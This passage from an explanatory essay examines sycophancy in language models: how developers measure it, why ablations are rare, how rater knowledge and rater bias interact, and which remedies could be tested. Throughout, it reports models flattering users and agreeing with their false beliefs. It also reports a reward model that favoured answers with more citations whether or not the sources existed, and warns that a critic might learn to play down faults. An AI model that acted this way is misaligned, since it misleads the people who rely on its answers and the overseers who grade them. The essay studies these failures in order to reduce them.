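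Aigazine describes this as a drop of roughly 30 to 40 per cent. But GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, so a comparison with GPT-5.1 makes GPT-5.2's improvement look larger. GPT-5.2 made 47 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34 per cent fewer answers with a major error. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27 and 21 per cent.

The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are unusually likely to cause errors, so the rates aren't comparable with the 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. This kind of test also covers only errors that users noticed, so it may miss the ones that people like Ana can't see.

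The same system card shows that a scoring rule can change which model scores higher. HealthBench, the test of medical answers, tends to reward long ones, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers shorter than that. GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before this adjustment, but Astra led 58.3 to 56.5 after it.

Anthropic reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in which the model can't search. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

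A model can do very well on one part of this benchmark and poorly on another. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for the share of questions answered correctly but only 15th for admitting ignorance instead of guessing. Suppose one model answers 75 questions in 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines the rest, while another answers 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. The first has a higher net score, but it guesses on 20 of the 25 questions it can't answer, while the second guesses on only 10 of 40.

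Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its users. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly on a factual benchmark, up from about 46 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The score for honesty about false premises rose only from 76 to 80 per cent. The tests differ in difficulty, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but a developer who measured only factual knowledge would have expected a much bigger change in how the model handles false premises.

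None of these developers' figures covers the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which came out in autumn 2026. OpenAI warns that scores on its safety benchmarks are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, because it keeps changing its graders, data and policies. The safest comparisons are between models that one developer tested at the same time with the same grader.

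### Why a better score rarely shows which remedy worked

Even if a developer's new model passes a sound test and really is less sycophantic, the developer will usually have changed many things since the previous model. OpenAI says that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the data mix in the earliest stage of training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It also used a large and varied set of examples to teach the model the company's written rules. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to follow its constitution, used synthetic data from other models, and employs crowdworkers to compare answers.

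xAI (2026) describes an unusually specific remedy in its model card for Grok 4.20. An AI judge rates how severe a model's bad behaviour is, and xAI lowers the reward to match. It does this both in tasks designed to provoke the behaviour and as a general penalty across other tasks. The harms that xAI measures include sycophancy, so this resembles the agreement penalty. But a low sycophancy score for Grok 4.20 wouldn't show that the penalty worked. For that, xAI would need a copy of the model trained in the same way without the penalty, a comparison known as an ablation.

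Ablations can be hard to interpret when remedies overlap. The following invented example shows how often a model agrees with false claims after training with new data, an agreement penalty, both or neither.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 20% | 12% |
| New data | 14% | 10% |

The penalty and the data together cut the rate from 20 to 10 per cent. The penalty seems to account for 8 of those 10 points if the developer adds it first, but only 4 if it is added second. Someone who sees only the total fall can't tell whether either remedy would have been enough alone. Testing every combination of five remedies would require training 32 models. Removing one remedy at a time would require only six, but it would understate the effect of remedies that do the same job. In the example, it would attribute 4 points to the penalty and 2 to the data, leaving 4 of the 10 unexplained.

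Differences in model size also make the remedies harder to judge, because a larger model usually knows more and may correct more false claims even if the developer does nothing about sycophancy. Using the same AI judge for training and testing, as in the medical rubric experiment, can also inflate the score. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them, but those tests concern obeying restrictions rather than sycophancy.

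Few developers publish ablations of their released models, because repeating a full training run is expensive. OpenAI didn't publish one even after the GPT-4o episode. Developers could spend less by saving a checkpoint before the last stages of training and repeating only those stages with one remedy removed. They could then test both versions on the same paired prompts, with and without a user profile.

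### Which remedies have been tested on their own

Researchers outside the largest training runs have tested most of the remedies in isolation, but often without showing that the remedy produces a less sycophantic or more accurate chat model. The table lists the closest controlled comparison for each remedy.

| Remedy | What researchers compared | What they have yet to compare |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Raters with and without critiques | Chat models trained on the two sets of ratings |
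| Quotations for raters | Raters with and without quotations | Chat models trained on the two sets of ratings |
| Expert raters | Experts' and other people's judgements of the same answers | Chat models trained on the two sets of ratings |
| Rating guidelines | Different instructions and training for people judging a driving game | Different guidelines for rating sycophantic answers |
| Rewards based on search results | Copies of a small model trained with different rewards | Copies of a large released model |
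| Rubrics for AI judges | Copies of small models trained with different rubrics | Copies of a large released model |
| Synthetic anti-sycophancy data | Models before and after one added stage of training | Released models with and without that stage |
| Agreement penalty | Ways of choosing among finished answers about poems | Chat models trained with and without the penalty |

Except for the agreement penalty, the remedies that act directly on the model therefore have the strongest evidence. Synthetic data has been tested most directly against sycophancy, while tests of rubrics and search-based rewards mostly measured answer quality and factual accuracy. For the remedies that act on raters, there is controlled evidence about the ratings but almost none about models trained on those ratings.

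The developers' scores for GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Grok 4.20 measure each model as a whole, including its versions of these remedies. The scores can show that a new model is better than the old one, but a developer with a limited budget couldn't use them to choose between hiring pharmacists, rewriting a rubric and adding a penalty.

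## Whether a remedy for one failure fixes the other

A developer who can use only one remedy would like it to fix both failures. A pharmacist's note might also make Ben take accuracy more seriously, or a rule against flattery might make Ana less easily swayed by a confident falsehood. The error formula gives the expected result if neither happens and each remedy fixes only the failure it was designed for.

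### Three groups with the same error rate

The overall error rate is E = k·b + (1 − k)·s, where k is the share of raters who know the truth, b is their error rate, and s is the error rate of those who don't. If k is 0.5, b is 0.1 and s is 0.7, then E is 0.05 + 0.35, or 40 per cent.

A good verification remedy, such as showing raters quotations, might raise k to 0.9. A perfect bias remedy would reduce b to 0 and leave uninformed raters guessing at random, with s at 0.5. The table shows the results for this mixed group and for two extreme groups. In the agreeable group, everyone knows the truth (k = 1) but 40 per cent choose the agreeing answer. In the uninformed group, few people know the truth (k = 0.2), nobody favours agreement, and those who don't know guess at random. All the numbers are illustrative.

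| Error rate | Mixed group | Agreeable group | Uninformed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Verification remedy only | 16% | 40% | 5% |
| Bias remedy only | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| Both | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In each extreme group, the remedy for the other failure changes nothing. In the mixed group both remedies help, and verification helps more, but only because the quotations raise k so much here. If they raised k to only 0.75, the error rate would be 25 per cent, the same as with the bias remedy.

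The 25 per cent error rate for the bias remedy is also optimistic. It holds only if uninformed raters lean towards the agreeing answer because they like agreement. If they lean that way because they believe the myth about antibiotics, s stays at 0.7 and the error rate falls only to 35 per cent.

In the mixed group, the verification remedy also raises the number of mistakes like Ben's from 5 to 9 in every 100 ratings, because some of the people who have just learned the truth also like being agreed with.

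### Whether knowing the truth cures a taste for agreement

The best argument that a remedy for one failure also fixes the other comes from Sharma and colleagues' misconceptions experiment, in which crowdworkers sided with the sycophantic reply more often as the truth got harder to see. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports something similar in language models, which gave in to a user more often when their own first answer had been wrong, though they also abandoned some correct answers.

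The chat model's knowledge can also limit the damage from biased ratings, because training has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false claim beforehand.

But none of this shows that raters like agreement less once they are informed. Raters can make more errors on hard questions simply because fewer of them know the answer. Better verification would remove those errors without changing Ben's taste for agreement.

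Evidence may also not help people who already have a view. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues studied became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators' attitudes towards AI affected how they responded to AI suggestions, even in an objective task involving tables of emissions. A rater who distrusts AI might dismiss an AI critic's correct comment, and one who admires AI might accept its report of a fault that isn't there.

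Raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, may also treat evidence as a matter of style. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a simple preference model that judged answers by four features, including the number of citations. It compared 3,600 pairs of answers, one from a raw model and one from a version with further training, and preferred the second 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, it rated them as tied in all but 48 of 904 pairs. It had learned almost nothing except to prefer more citations, whether or not the sources existed. Human raters may be more discerning, but a developer who asks for citations to help raters who cannot check an answer should make sure that raters who tend to prefer the wrong answer don't favour answers just for having citations.

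The strongest objection is that people can prefer the wrong answer even to questions that have no factual answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with two sets of instructions that made it sycophantic to different degrees, and with "objective" instructions that put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the model was right 82 per cent of the time with the objective instructions, 60 per cent with no special instructions and 9 per cent with the most sycophantic ones.

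About 200 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

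A note with the facts would not have changed these ratings, because nobody had a false belief about whether the working week should be shorter. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the version without instructions, so participants may have been penalizing blunt disagreement more than rewarding extra flattery. But each participant used only one version, and some may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its independence.

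Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related pattern in existing ratings. When users made claims about their own actions or work that nobody else could verify, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment showed a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. Agreement is often harmless in such cases, but when it isn't, neither a critic nor a search engine could supply the missing fact.

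Verification therefore helps with the part of apparent preference bias that comes from people relying on agreement when they are unsure. There is no good evidence that it changes what people like once they know the facts.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

If raters like warmth, training on their choices should make a model warmer, which may in turn make it less accurate. The clearest test of whether warmth reduces accuracy is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

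The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on four tests, which covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They had apparently kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering people, which is closer to Ben's mistake than to Ana's. A developer who saw only the extra medical errors might hire doctors to supply better facts, even though the tone of the training examples caused the errors.

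To check that fine-tuning itself had not caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the test conditions. So changing a model's style sometimes made it more accurate without teaching it any new facts.

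Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, including a version that kept ChatGPT's original answers. Models trained on the original answers lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. On a test of common falsehoods, for example, Llama's score fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of answer. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long conversations in training and short factual questions in the tests.

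The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, whereas Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion, and smaller models may forget more during any fine-tuning. In the *Nature* study, the only model that lost general knowledge was also the smallest.

Shi and colleagues then built training data that resembled the tests more closely. In one version every answer was warm, and in the other the tone suited the subject, for example firm when a user was wrong and warm when they needed emotional support. The table shows the percentages of correct answers to trivia questions and of honest answers under pressure on MASK.

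| Model | Trivia: before | Trivia: all warm | Honesty: before | Honesty: all warm | Honesty: tone to suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 66 | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 51 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49 | 49 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Training on uniformly warm answers made all three models less honest under pressure but barely affected their knowledge. This supports the view that warmth can do harm without loss of knowledge. But the honesty test has only 125 items, and in the earlier experiment with ChatGPT conversations, the warm models scored higher on it than the models trained on the original answers.

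Training models to use a suitable tone did little to reduce sycophancy. On a separate test in which users stated their opinions, Llama improved the most, but it avoided the sycophantic answer only 9.6 per cent of the time after training, up from 3.7 per cent before. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers have to target sycophancy explicitly.

Both teams trained models on example answers and used no ratings. Their results show how a warmer style can affect a model, but not how much of that style comes from raters like Ben.

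### Whether removing a bias helps anyone see errors

Bias remedies can improve accuracy indirectly. An unsure rater who stops treating a confident tone as evidence will make fewer mistakes, which is why s falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in the mixed group. A rater told to put accuracy first may also spend more time checking. But an unsure rater without bias is still guessing, and most bias remedies work only if the correct answer is already known.

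Remedies for raters who prefer the wrong answer can fail when nobody knows the right one. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics work against flu, and nobody involved knows otherwise. Wei and colleagues' filter would drop the question from the synthetic data. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues would not apply, because nobody would have marked the premise as false. An AI judge instructed to put truth first would rate the agreeing answer as accurate and reward it. The model would still recommend the antibiotic, even though all three remedies had worked as designed.

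Work on reward models also suggests that removing a bias adds little knowledge. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to reduce reward models' reliance on features such as length and exclamation marks. The method made the models more accurate on pairs where the better answer had less of the feature, for example because it was shorter, but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

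A crude remedy can even make a reward model worse at judging quality. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a reward model trained on ratings biased towards formatting favoured answers with bold text 89 per cent of the time and answers with lists 92.5 per cent of the time. Filtering out the biased pairs reduced this preference somewhat, but the model did substantially worse on a general benchmark, presumably because some of the discarded pairs also contained useful information about quality.

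Remedies that help raters check answers also depend on controlling bias. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques had planted bugs to check against, but style could still sway them when two critiques both mentioned the bug. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. For instance, if contractors prefer tactful critiques, the critic may learn to play down serious faults, and Ana would underestimate those faults.

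Each kind of remedy therefore depends on the other, but bias remedies are the more dependent. On a factual question, a bias remedy can do very little until someone can tell which answer is true. A critic trained on somewhat biased ratings can still be useful, as CriticGPT was.

### An experiment that combines both remedies

No published experiment seems to have compared raters given a verification remedy, a bias remedy, both, or neither. The closest is the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Within each half, the researchers also told some participants about a £6 bonus.

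Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Someone who began undecided would have ended up about 74 per cent confident in the model's answer with the arguments and 83 per cent without them. The bonus had no significant effect, but it was a weak incentive to put accuracy first because it depended on whether a participant's way of questioning the model later helped an AI to answer similar questions. The participants also judged which answer was true and never said which they preferred.

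A suitable experiment could keep this four-group design and change the remedies:

1. Specialists choose pairs of answers for which they agree on the better one. The user is right in half of the prompts, and the worse answer is sometimes warm and sometimes neutral.
2. The researchers assign raters at random to four groups. One sees quotations that settle the factual question, one practises putting accuracy before warmth, one does both and one does neither.
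3. Raters who don't get the useful quotations read passages of the same length on the same subject that don't settle the question. Otherwise, simply being handed a text might hint that accuracy matters.
4. After choosing an answer, each rater says which claim they believe. This measures k separately from the choice.
5. The researchers train a reward model and a copy of the same chat model on each group's ratings, then test all four copies on new prompts.

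Two comparisons would show whether a remedy for one failure also helps with the other. On claims that nearly everyone already knows to be false, quotations can't raise k much, so if they still reduce errors, they must be weakening raters' preference for agreement. On hard questions where both answers are equally warm, well written and agreeable, there is little bias to remove. If practice in putting accuracy first still reduces errors there, raters are probably checking more carefully, and measuring how long they spend would help confirm this.

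The first results would not require many raters. If the groups' error rates matched those of the mixed group in the table, about 150 independent ratings per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias remedy's 15-point effect. The remedies also overlap. Separately they remove 24 and 15 points, but together they remove 35 instead of 39, because either remedy can correct an uninformed rater who likes agreement. Detecting that 4-point overlap would take about 3,000 independent ratings per group, and more in practice, since ratings by the same person are not independent.

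Researchers could run a cheaper version without raters by training four copies of a small model. Two would be trained with a reward based on search results and two with an ordinary reward, and one copy in each pair would also be trained on synthetic anti-sycophancy data. Errors on questions where the user states no opinion would measure each copy's factual accuracy, and the extra errors when the user states a false belief would measure deference. If the remedies are as separate as the formula assumes, the search-based reward should mainly reduce errors on questions with no stated opinion, and the synthetic data should mainly reduce the extra errors caused by false beliefs.

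### Which failure to repair first

Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer's best option is to find out which failure causes more errors, fix it and measure again. The mixed group shows how this could work.

The developer collects ordinary ratings and finds that 40 per cent are wrong. A short quiz shows that half of the raters know the relevant facts, so k is 0.5. When the developer gives raters a note with the facts, 10 per cent still choose the agreeing answer, so b is about 0.1. The formula then gives s = (0.40 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.7. Informed raters therefore account for 5 of the 40 percentage points of error, and uninformed raters for 35.

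The reversal test then shows why the uninformed raters make mistakes. The overall error rate will fall to 15 per cent if they like agreement, but only to 35 per cent if they believe the myth. They lack knowledge in both cases, but a bias remedy would also help them much only if they like agreement.

The developer should do this separately for different kinds of question, because the balance can vary and an average could hide a serious bias in the cases that matter most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

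In this example the developer starts with verification and raises k to 0.9. Sixteen per cent of ratings are still wrong, with informed raters accounting for 9 points and uninformed ones for 7, so bias has become the larger problem. More quotations would help less than before. Even if they informed every rater, 10 per cent of ratings would still be wrong, whereas a perfect bias remedy would reduce the rate to 5 per cent.

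The larger term isn't always the best one to start with, because its remedy may be weak or expensive. If experts cost too much and quotations would raise k only to 0.6, the error rate would fall to 34 per cent, and better guidelines might reduce errors more for less money. For personal advice, where there may be no fact to look up, the developer would do better to start with written standards and raters who are not judging answers about themselves.

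Each new measurement should also include users who are right, in case a remedy has made the model contradict them.
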